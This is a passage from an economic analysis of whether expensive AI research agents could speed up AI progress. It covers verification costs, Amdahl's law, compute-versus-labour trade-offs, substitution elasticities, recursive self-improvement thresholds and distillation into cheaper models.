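Extended reasoning, which uses extra computation, did help the agents. In pilot runs with it switched off, they skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers. Kirgis and colleagues tentatively suggest that more reasoning at each step might improve the work further. The $500-an-hour system is expensive because it works longer on each problem. It might show better judgement if it uses the additional computation to decide what to do next, but no test has yet measured how much better.

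A company could also spend a larger budget on repeated attempts. Suppose one run in ten produced a publishable paper, each run cost $1,200 in inference, and an expert who costs $500 an hour needed two days, or $8,000, to judge each result. Leaving out the cost of experiments, each publishable paper would cost ($1,200 + $8,000) / 0.1 = $92,000. This is much less than the $250,000 it would cost for a researcher to spend 500 hours on the same paper at the same rate.

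The experiments can't rule out a success rate of one in ten, since an agent with that rate would fail three times in a row 73 percent of the time. But the papers were well below the required standard and shared many faults, which suggests a lower rate. At one success in a hundred, each good paper would cost $920,000, including $800,000 to pay experts to read mostly bad papers.

If an AI reviewer could reliably pick out the one good paper in ten at little expense, an expert would have to read only that paper, and the total cost would fall from $92,000 to $20,000. The AI reviewer in the shadow evaluations was right to reject the drafts, but it was given no good papers, so we can't tell whether it could recognise one or would have rejected everything.

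These results may also soon be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's abilities on AI research. By November 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second on its general index of AI models. A better model might fail less often at the same cost.

### Cheap and costly checks

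Across these tests, agents have done best where it takes little time or money to find out whether an attempt has worked.

| Task | What it takes to check a result | How the AI compared with people | Published cost of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Repeated training runs of a few minutes or less | Four of 77 records, similar to recent human ones | None |
| Anthropic's training-code task | Automatic tests and a timer | 52 times faster, against 4 times for a researcher in four to eight hours | None |
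| Learning from a weak teacher | Training for less than two hours, then an automatic score | 0.97 of the gap, against 0.23 | $22 per agent-hour, including training |
| Ten alignment failures | About 30 minutes of training, then automatic benchmarks | Ahead on all seven failures with human ideas | $4 per agent-hour, inference only |
| Open research questions | Days of an expert's time | Experts rejected both papers | $1,130 and $1,235 per run, inference only |

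This pattern matches the expected order of difficulty in AI research, from code optimisation, the easiest part, to choosing questions, the hardest. But the difficulty of checking results may not be the only reason for it. The scored tasks also resemble programming, for which AI companies have plenty of training data, and agents can make a lot of progress on them with known techniques. A fairer test would give agents open questions whose answers happened to be easy to check accurately, but such questions are hard to find.

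The agents with published prices also cost much less than the researchers, at $4 or $22 an hour, although an agent-hour may contain more or less work than a human hour. They are good evidence that AI can do some research tasks at a reasonable price, but they are not examples of a system too expensive for ordinary work. The $500-an-hour system could add the most where today's cheap agents fail, which is mainly in the parts of research where checking is expensive. There is no evidence yet that more expensive systems do better in those parts.

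People also have to build the quick checks. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Designing evaluations gets harder as the research problems get harder. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only after an AI system has been working for days. If each test takes days instead of half an hour, agents will test far fewer ideas, however cheap their labour is.

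Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many alignment research tasks have no clear standard of success, and that people and agents could both miss the same systematic errors on them. A company would then count failed work as successful and build on it. In the shadow evaluations, an expert caught the false conclusion that no useful signal existed. Without that expert, a company might have accepted it and abandoned the whole approach after a handful of failed attempts.

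## How far extra research labour speeds up progress

Even if AI does its share of the research perfectly, people still have to choose the questions, and training runs still take time and chips. Premise 3 is that extra research labour speeds up progress anyway. The size of the speedup depends on how much of the work that labour covers and how well it can make up for a shortage of other inputs.

### The part of the work that stays slow

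Consider a research project that lasts ten weeks. The team spends four weeks writing code, two weeks planning and interpreting results, and four weeks waiting for training runs. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would take six weeks, so it would go 1.67 times as fast. In general, if a share s of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up is

1 / (1 − s)

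Automating half of the work makes the project at most twice as fast, and automating 90 percent makes it at most ten times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. The project reaches these limits only if AI does its share instantly. If AI does 90 percent of the work at ten times the original speed, the whole project goes only 5.3 times as fast.

Even if AI instantly did everything the team does in this example, the four weeks of training runs would remain, which limits the speed-up to a factor of 2.5. But the rule assumes that the steps follow one another and that the project stays the same. A team that can write code instantly might plan its experiments better and need fewer of them, or work on a second project while it waits. The rule is therefore more useful for estimating how long one project takes than how much a whole company gets done.

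The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds the same idea into a model of a laboratory with a fixed budget. Research consists of many tasks, and a parameter θ sets how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. At θ = −1, the tasks combine as they do in Amdahl's law. Jones assumes that a third of the budget goes on machines and other costs besides labour. If the machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law accounts for a factor of 1.5, and the laboratory gains another factor of 1.5 by spending the money it saves on the remaining tasks. A company that couldn't find more researchers would get less of that second factor.

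Progress speeds up much more if machines take over more kinds of task. If infinitely good machines also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, progress could go four times as fast. If they took over 90 percent, it could go 225 times as fast. These figures again assume θ = −1, which an earlier study by Jones and a co-author found to be typical across hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That study compared teams of different people, so it is only indirect evidence about AI and chips.

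Jones also shows that if machines are only just worth their cost, giving them all the remaining tasks would not speed up progress at all, because a dollar buys the same amount of research either way. This applies to the $500-an-hour system when it replaces researchers who cost $500 an hour. The model takes wages as given, so it leaves out companies that can't hire all the researchers they want.

### When AI labour and experiments share chips

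A company that can't hire enough researchers can run AI instead, but the AI uses chips that could have run experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour, but leaves the division of chips between AI researchers and their experiments to future work. A simple formula is enough to show what that division does to an expensive system:

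R = (L + K/c)^a × (E − K)^(1−a)

- R is research effort.
- L is the number of human researchers.
- E is the yearly compute budget for research, in dollars.
- K is the part of that budget the company spends on AI labour.
- c is the cost of one researcher-year of AI labour.
- a is the percentage by which R rises when total labour rises by 1 percent.

The first bracket is total labour and the second is the compute left for experiments. The formula is an illustration, not an estimate for any real company.

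Moving the first dollar from experiments to AI labour buys 1/c of a researcher-year. This raises total labour by a fraction 1/(cL), and so raises R by a/(cL). It also cuts experimental compute by a fraction 1/E, which lowers R by (1 − a)/E. The move pays if the gain is larger than the loss, which is true when

c < aE / ((1 − a)L)

Suppose the company has 1,000 researchers and a compute budget of $5 billion, and a is 0.5. The limit is then $5 million per researcher-year, or $2,500 an hour. The $500-an-hour system costs $1 million per researcher-year, so it is well worth running.

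The company should keep moving money from experimental compute to AI labour until the gain from the next dollar equals the loss, which happens at K = aE − (1 − a)cL. Here K is $2.5 billion − $0.5 billion = $2 billion. This buys 2,000 researcher-years, which triples total labour, while experimental compute falls from $5 billion to $3 billion. R rises by a factor of √(3 × 0.6) = 1.34, or 34 percent. If the AI labour had come with its own chips, R would have risen by 73 percent, so competition for chips removes more than half of the gain.

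The limit depends on E/L, the compute budget per researcher, which is $5 million here. Researchers' wages don't appear in it because the company already employs its 1,000 people and gives up experiments, not wages, to get more labour. If each researcher already has a lot of compute, losing some of it does little harm and extra labour is worth more. Doubling the compute budget would double the limit to $10 million.

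Wages matter again if the company can hire more people, because AI labour is then worth no more than it would cost to hire someone instead. A company that could hire freely would keep hiring until the most it would pay for extra labour fell to the wage. If that limit is far above the wage, the company can't get the people it wants.

This makes the choice of a = 0.5 important. The company in the example spends $1 billion on salaries and $5 billion on compute. If it had freely chosen that mix as the best one, a would be one-sixth. The limit would be exactly $1 million, and the $500-an-hour system would add nothing.

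Salaries make up an estimated third or so of the cost of training models, which suggests a value of about one-third. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* similarly gives compute a weight of about two-thirds. The table shows how much R rises at each price if the company divides its compute optimally.

| Price of AI labour per hour | Rise in R if a = 1/2 | Rise in R if a = 1/3 |
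|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 0% | 0% |
| $1,250 | 6% | 0% |
| $500 | 34% | 9% |
| $250 | 74% | 25% |
| $50 | 261% | 99% |

At $500 an hour, the gain is useful but modest, and it becomes large only after the price has fallen a long way. The share of OpenAI's research compute that went to coding inference rose 100-fold, as one would expect when AI labour gets cheaper or better, but this doesn't show how much research effort rose.

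The formula also assumes that AI can do everything a researcher does. In the earlier example of a 40-hour project, a researcher still had to do 16 hours of the work, so AI could raise total labour at most 2.5-fold. At $500 an hour and a = 0.5, the company would spend $1.5 billion on AI labour and R would rise by 32 percent, almost as much as if AI could do everything. At $50 an hour, R would rise by 56 percent instead of 261 percent. As the system gets cheaper, its missing skills therefore replace its price as the main limit on the gain.

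### How well labour can replace experiments

More labour can sometimes make up for fewer experiments, because researchers can design each experiment more carefully or pick the most promising ones. But they eventually have to test their ideas, and more thought can't replace a large training run. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ percent more compute per worker.

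The formula for R has σ = 1. Labour and compute are good substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When they are complements, extra labour achieves less and less unless compute grows too. The table repeats the calculation for the same company, with the system costing $500 an hour and a starting value of 0.5 for a.

| σ | Best spending on AI labour | Rise in R | Most that unlimited free labour could do |
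|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.85 billion | 15% | Double R |
| 1 | $2 billion | 34% | No limit |
| 2.58 | $4.6 billion | About 100% | No limit |

If σ is 0.5, a company that spent $2 billion on AI labour, the best amount when σ is 1, would gain nothing, because the lost experiments would cancel out the benefit of the extra labour. As σ approaches zero, the best amount to spend and the gain from spending it both shrink to zero. How many of its chips a company should give to AI researchers therefore depends heavily on σ.

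In a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Epoch AI wrote that it knew of no good estimate for AI research, and that inputs are often complements in other parts of the economy.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of four companies up to 2024: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour, and compute per employee rose proportionally more than the relative price fell. Their estimate was 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are good substitutes.

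The other version of the model assumes that an experiment is useful only if it runs near the scale of the company's largest models. It therefore counts the number of such experiments the company can afford instead of the amount of compute. As models grew, the price of each near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they could not replace the experiments with labour. The estimate of σ from this version is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

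The two estimates conflict because the same spending has two possible explanations. The companies may have bought more compute because it had become cheap, or because experiments had become expensive and they couldn't do without them. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the version that uses raw compute. But if that version were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it completely.

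The data also include only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. A wrong ratio could distort both estimates if the true ratio changed over time, but not if it stayed constant. The estimate for near-frontier experiments is especially vulnerable because the assumption fixes the number of those experiments in advance. The staff figures include people outside research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

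In most of their checks, the estimate for raw compute stayed above 1 and the estimate for near-frontier experiments stayed near or below zero. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowered the raw compute estimate to 1.49. Calculating the price of compute differently lowered it to 0.89, which would make labour and compute weak complements. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

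All the data also come from companies whose labour was almost entirely human. An estimate of 2.58 implies that the company in the table should give AI researchers more than 90 percent of its compute, leaving very little for experiments. None of the four companies had tried an allocation like that, so their past choices are poor evidence of what it would achieve.

Besides randomised experiments inside companies, Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, in which companies ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The answers would only be opinions, but they would come from people whose job is to divide up these resources.

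AI might also ease the shortage of compute directly. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers can reliably predict full-scale results from experiments a thousand times smaller, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. They treat this predictive ability as fixed, but an AI system that improved it would reduce the compute each experiment needs, as well as adding labour.

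Finally, a rise in research effort may not speed up progress by the same amount. Researchers working at the same time may duplicate one another's work, so Whitfill and Wu raise effort to a power λ of at most 1. If λ were 0.5, a 34 percent rise in R would speed up progress by only 16 percent.

### What researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about how much more labour would help. The interviewers asked each researcher to imagine that AI replaced every employee with 30 copies, each as skilled as the employee but 30 times as fast. This would give the company 900 times as much labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate.

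Forethought summarises the answers as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. The most cautious researcher thought three years of progress would take two, and 30 years of progress would take ten. The most optimistic thought 60 years of progress would take three. Another expected three years of progress to happen ten times as fast, but ten years of progress only about three times as fast.

These answers suggest that extra labour helps less than a = 0.5 implies. With a fixed amount of experimental compute and λ = 1, 900 times the labour would speed up progress 30-fold at a = 0.5, and about tenfold at a = 1/3. Twofold and 20-fold speed-ups correspond to a values of about 0.1 and 0.44. These values are averages over a 900-fold increase, though. The first extra researchers would probably help more than the last, so a smaller increase might have a larger proportional effect.

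Most of the researchers named the time and compute needed for experiments as the main obstacle. One said experiments were already waiting for chips. They also doubted that small experiments could always replace large ones, because some techniques work only in large models. One example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-2.

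The researchers disagreed most about research management. One thought that better allocation of people and chips could speed up a project 10- to 100-fold, while another expected a gain of 5 percent. Their estimates of the speedup from removing all bugs ranged from 5 percent to fivefold. They agreed more about work that needs little compute. When code takes longer to write than to run, faster coding lets a team do many more small experiments. One researcher expected abundant labour to be particularly useful for scaffolding and fine-tuning. An expensive system might therefore be most useful for work that leaves most of the chips free.

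In the interviews, however, the AI workers had their own chips, separate from the company's compute budget. For a company with 1,000 researchers, 900 times as much labour at $500 an hour would cost $900 billion a year, or 180 times the $5 billion compute budget in the example. The estimates therefore describe what very cheap AI labour might do. The sample of five people is also very small, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. They answered before AI agents could do most of the research tasks that agents can do now.

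### Growth spurts

AI is unlikely to help equally with every part of training a model. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows again. Their simplest example is a process with two necessary steps whose compute costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the steps, overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

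Suppose the two steps use 50 units of compute each, and AI can improve only the second. The first time AI doubles A₂, total compute falls from 100 units to 75, and A rises by 33 percent. The second doubling cuts total compute to 62.5 units and raises A by 20 percent, and the third raises A by only 11 percent. The first step still uses 50 units however efficient the second becomes, so A can at most double, which is Amdahl's law again, applied to compute instead of time.

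The improvement stalls unless AI also learns to improve the first step. During the first doubling, however, the company might think that a lasting acceleration has begun.

A spurt can end even sooner if the second step has little room for improvement. For example, if that step were a kernel already at half its maximum possible efficiency, the spurt would stop after the first gain of 33 percent.

A spurt can also end because the AI has found everything it is able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give the mathematics behind METR's comparison of research to picking apples. People can reach every apple on the tree, while an agent can reach only the lowest share, λ. (This λ has nothing to do with the penalty for working in parallel.) The share of apples left on the tree is

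λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

where x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A measure how quickly each dollar finds apples within reach. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high apples, which only people can pick.

As with the expenditure horizon, the company should switch from the agent to people once the next dollar would buy as much if spent on people as on the agent. The agent is worth using only if λr_A is greater than r_H. An agent that can reach half the apples must therefore find those within its reach more than twice as fast per dollar as people do. A higher price lowers r_A, so an expensive agent must either work very fast or be able to reach a large share of the apples.

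The table compares two invented agents in a case where $1 million of human work would find 63 percent of the apples.

| | Cheap agent | Expensive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of apples within reach | 50% | 90% |
| Speed per dollar, compared with people | 5 times | 1.5 times |
| Best amount to spend | $280,000 | $1 million |
| Share of all apples found | 37.5% | 70% |
| Cost of the same progress from people | $470,000 | $1.2 million |

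The two agents save nearly the same amount of money, about $200,000 each. But the expensive one replaces more than two and a half times as much human work, which makes it much more useful to a company that can't hire. This advantage depends on more expensive agents being able to do more of the work, which tests on open research questions haven't yet shown.

Results from real agents fit the general pattern. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 of them worked, and together they cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11 percent. Most of the examples Cunningham and Shetty describe were small adjustments, including changes of random seed, which alter only the starting point of the calculation.

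One earlier source puts the total value of what an agent can find at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another. METR later measured a lower value on the NanoGPT speedrun, where the best model's expenditure horizon of $3,300 would pay for 22 hours of work at $150 an hour.

In this model, people find the same proportion of the remaining apples per dollar before and after the agent has worked. The agent therefore makes progress jump ahead once, and then progress returns to its earlier pace. A better agent reaches higher apples and causes another jump.

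Cunningham and Shetty expect progress to look smoother in practice, because companies release new AI models often and each human discovery gives agents new things to improve. A company that gets a better AI model every few months could therefore see faster progress for years, but only while each one finds improvements that the previous one could not. Cunningham and Shetty's own model of progress leaves out the shortage of experimental compute and the help AI gives people who still direct the work.

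## How research gains feed back into capability and cost

Premise 4 is that AI research can produce the better models needed to keep progress going. If the $500-an-hour system discovers a more efficient way of training, the company can use that method to train a stronger or cheaper AI researcher, which may make the next discovery sooner.

People often call this recursive self-improvement. METR's *economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) notes that some use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. It is already happening by the looser definition, but researchers have to measure how strong the feedback is to tell whether it meets the stricter one.

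### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues measure each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. In their model, better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They have a direct effect, which can help (experiments get cheaper) or hurt (the easy ideas are gone). They also raise narrow capability, and a more capable AI discovers more. With staff and chips held fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

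direct effect + (effect of algorithms on narrow capability × effect of narrow capability on discovery) > 1

The threshold is one because growth is measured as a percentage of current efficiency. Suppose algorithmic efficiency stands at 100 and rises by 10 a year, which is 10 percent. Once efficiency reaches 200, a gain of 20 a year is still 10 percent. The growth rate rises only if the yearly gain more than doubles when efficiency doubles.

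Now suppose that a 1 percent improvement in algorithms directly raises the yearly gain by 0.4 percent. It also raises narrow capability by 0.8 percent, and each 1 percent of narrow capability raises the gain by 0.5 percent. The loop through capability therefore adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 percent, for a total of 0.8 percent. Because the total is below 1, growth still slows down unless the company adds staff or chips, even though AI is helping with research. If a later system doubled the last effect from 0.5 to 1, the total would be 1.2 and growth would speed up. The elasticities along the loop multiply, so one low elasticity keeps the loop's effect small.

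Broad capability doesn't appear in this condition. For broad capability to accelerate too, the total has to exceed one after adding what Cunningham and colleagues call a "superelasticity", which measures how the effect of better algorithms on broad capability changes as algorithms improve.

In the example with a total of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency makes efficiency grow about 15 percent faster. Suppose the superelasticity is −0.3, perhaps because the company is running out of data on ordinary work. Each doubling then also weakens the effect on broad capability by about 19 percent. The total falls to 0.9, so broad capability grows 7 percent more slowly after each doubling, even though research is accelerating.

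### How strong the loop is now

To put numbers on the loop, Cunningham and colleagues treat research effort as the only input to discovery. If the direct effect is below one, the condition becomes

return to research × effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the calculation sets the return at 1. Capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. In past data, 1 percent more training compute raised a model's score by about 0.065 points, and the calculation assumes that algorithms 1 percent better do the same. This makes the last factor 6.5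 in the formula's units, so each extra point must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came with those 16 points, each point added about 9 percent to productivity, and the loop's strength would be 0.56 on a scale where the threshold is 1.

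That estimate is high, both because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high and because research effort also includes experiments, so it rises by less than staff productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable or fast. Spread over the same 16 points, that gain would be only 2 to 4 percent per point.

The threshold is also uncertain because it depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate. Throughout the table, research effort triples each year.

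| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the generous figure of 9 percent would be above the threshold. But the tenfold figure covers every stage of making a model, and the threshold would be higher than 7 percent if research effort also grew more than threefold in that period. The calculation doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration, although most combinations of these numbers put the loop below the threshold.

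Another estimate of the same link starts with the share of research spending that goes to AI labour. In the model, the effort gained per point is this share multiplied by γ, which measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. Multiplied by 6.5, these estimates imply that a 1 percent improvement in algorithms is worth about 1 to 2 percent more AI labour. If the return to research is 1, the loop reaches the threshold only if AI labour takes up a large enough share of the research budget, which ranges from about half to all of it depending on γ.

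The $500-an-hour system falls short of that. If labour and experiments matter equally, the company with 1,000 researchers in the earlier example would spend $2 billion on the system, a third of its research budget, and the strength of the loop would be between 0.33 and 0.65. If experiments matter twice as much as labour, the share would fall to a sixth and the strength to between 0.16 and 0.33.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the calculation above, a company that spent 10 percent of its research budget on AI labour would fall short by the same factor. Naam adds that better data are needed and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

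The loop may not stay this weak, mainly because its links change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Citing their work, Chan and colleagues conclude that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. That conclusion and Naam's figure could both be right if the loop is several times too weak today but getting stronger quickly. How quickly it is getting stronger is a more important unknown than how strong it is now.

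### What full automation would change

In a Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine a later stage, when AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. They begin with a toy model in which one AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, running an AI takes half as much computing power, so the same chips can run two AIs.

Suppose the second doubling takes six papers, which two AIs write in three months, and the third takes 18, which four AIs write in four and a half months. If the number of papers keeps tripling, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows. Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers, which the two AIs write in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps growing by half each time, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Including the first doubling, the intervals add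 up to eight months, at which point the toy model reaches infinite efficiency.

Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. With r = 0.7, each doubling of software quality takes 35 percent longer than the last, whereas with r = 3 it takes 37 percent less time.

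Eth and Davidson's evidence comes mostly from older areas of computing. Epoch AI's central estimates of r were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The estimates for image recognition ranged from 0.8 to 2.4. These figures leave out some kinds of progress, including better fine-tuning and entirely new abilities, each of which might double r. Eth and Davidson therefore put r at about 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments and the AIs in Eth and Davidson's scenario would not.

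These adjustments are judgements, and the final range runs from well below 1 to well above it. Chan and colleagues cite newer central estimates of r, from three areas of AI research, of 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed at that level after full automation and nothing else held research back.

These figures look much more favourable to an acceleration than the earlier calibration, mostly because AI does more of the research in the scenarios behind them. Cunningham and colleagues' return to research, like r, measures how much progress extra effort produces, and its value of 1 lies within Eth and Davidson's range. In Eth and Davidson's scenario, AI does all of the work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* similarly assumes that AI labour grows in proportion to the quality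 of software. In a company where people still do much of the work, an improvement in AI raises only part of the research effort.

The first AI able to do all the research could still be expensive to run. Eth and Davidson suggest that it might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand experts. In their model, this high cost makes the first doubling take longer, but it doesn't change r, the returns to research that determine whether the next doubling comes sooner.

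Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a different model. He defines a "reproduction number", which works like the one for an epidemic:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of this effect that survives testing and makes it into the next AI model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next round of development. In this mathematical model, adding staff or compute speeds up progress without changing R. A company can therefore progress very rapidly with R below 1, or pass the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration.

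Burtsev's χ is a particular problem for an expensive system whose work is hard to check. If researchers have time to test only a quarter of its good ideas, the feedback is a quarter of what it could be. But ideas also spread between companies. Suppose a gain at either of two rival companies leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same company and 0.4 times as large at the other. Neither company would pass the threshold of 1 alone, but together they would, because 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1.

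The time needed to build each new model also limits the acceleration. In Burtsev's model, if R is 1.5 and a new model takes six months to build, gains can grow by at most 50% every six months, however many AI researchers the company runs. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues more generally that growth can't approach infinity in a finite time unless the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero. In the toy model, the third doubling takes only about five weeks, but training a frontier model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

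A company could shorten that time by improving an existing model through fine-tuning or scaffolding, or by using part of each efficiency gain to train faster. Eth and Davidson give the example of a 30-fold gain, which could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for a larger model. Using part of the gain for speed makes the next system less capable than it could have been, so each cycle of a faster loop produces a smaller improvement.

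### How long a tenfold price gap lasts

The feedback can be too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration and still close the tenfold gap between the $500-an-hour system and the $50 office worker. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and running costs fall in proportion, the time this takes is

ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 years, or about 25 months

If the system speeds up research, the price falls sooner. The table uses the gains in research effort calculated earlier for the company with 1,000 researchers and adds a case in which research goes twice as fast.

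| Increase in the speed of research | Time for a tenfold price drop |
|---|---|
| None | 25 months |
| 9% (experiments matter twice as much as labour) | 23 months |
| 34% (labour and experiments matter equally) | 19 months |
| 100% | 13 months |

The gain in research effort would grow as the price falls, because the company could buy more AI labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, the gain rises from 34 percent at $500 an hour to 261 percent at $50. If progress sped up in proportion to effort, this price drop would take about 12 months instead of 19. But faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. If each doubling of efficiency doubles the effort needed for the next equal percentage gain, the drop would take about 17 months. The 12-month and 17-month estimates both assume that the company's staff and compute budget keep growing as before.

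All these estimates assume that better training methods also lower running costs. This has happened before in image recognition, where Eth and Davidson report OpenAI's findings that the compute needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every 16 months, and the compute needed to run one halved about every 15. For language models, they estimate that both halve roughly every six months, which would close a tenfold gap in running costs in 20 months. But when a system is expensive because it thinks for a long time, a better training method lowers its price only if the new model can reach the same result with less thinking.

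The company also has to choose the lower price. Eth and Davidson describe the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly a cut in running costs, and the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as a gain in capability. Developers are usually more excited by capability gains.

Checking costs also limit how far the price can fall. In the earlier coding task, checking came to $50 for each hour of work replaced, so even with free inference the system would only match the office worker's wage. Getting below that wage would require a higher success rate or cheaper checks.

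The gap might instead close very quickly. To close it within three months through better algorithms alone, research would have to be about eight times as fast. Competition and cheaper hardware also lower prices, so a somewhat smaller speed-up might be enough.

Even such a short gap could matter. Once running costs have fallen tenfold, the money that used to buy an hour of work at the level of a top expert could buy an hour from a considerably better system, so the company might not end up in nearly the same position as if the original system had been cheap from the start.

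While the system is expensive, the company could also have a weaker model that costs far less than a person. One hour of the $500-an-hour system costs as much as 100 hours of a $5-an-hour model. The weaker model would be better for trying out many settings, and the expensive one for interpreting surprising results. The company would probably use both, so it would need the expensive system for less work.

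### Teaching cheaper models

A company can make an expensive model's abilities cheaper without waiting for better algorithms. It can have the model write many worked examples and train a smaller model to imitate them, a method called distillation. The company pays the high price once, for the examples, and then runs the smaller model at a low price. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* lists distillation among the ways to lower running costs, along with doing calculations at lower numerical precision.

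An AI system that is too expensive for office work can still produce training data for a cheaper model that many offices would use. Suppose the $500-an-hour system spends 10,000 hours writing examples of office work, at a cost of $5 million, and a smaller model trained on them does the work for $25 an hour, including checking. That is $25 an hour less than the office worker costs, so the savings cover the $5 million after 200,000 hours of work, which is about what 100 full-time workers do in a year.

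In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using its large reasoning model R1 to help produce about 800,000 training examples for six smaller models. One with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved about 70 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, solved about 80 percent. The smaller model kept most of R1's ability on this test and needed much less computation per token.

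Mathematics suits this method because a program can compare each final answer with the correct one and discard the failures. For business plans or legal strategies, the company would need experts to remove the bad examples, or the smaller model would learn the expensive one's mistakes. Distillation also transfers only what the expensive model can do, so a system that is good at improving algorithms but poor at accounting can't be used to train a smaller model to do accounting well.

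Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that the effects of spending more on inference depend on whether companies use the extra inference to serve customers or to train models. If they use it only to serve customers, the first human-level models have less impact because each copy is expensive to run. If they use it to train other models, its high cost matters less to later users. An expensive system could then affect the wider economy even if no customer paid to use it.

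### From narrow to broad capability

An AI that is good only at AI research has to lead to AI with abilities it lacks before it can affect ordinary offices, because lowering its price isn't enough.

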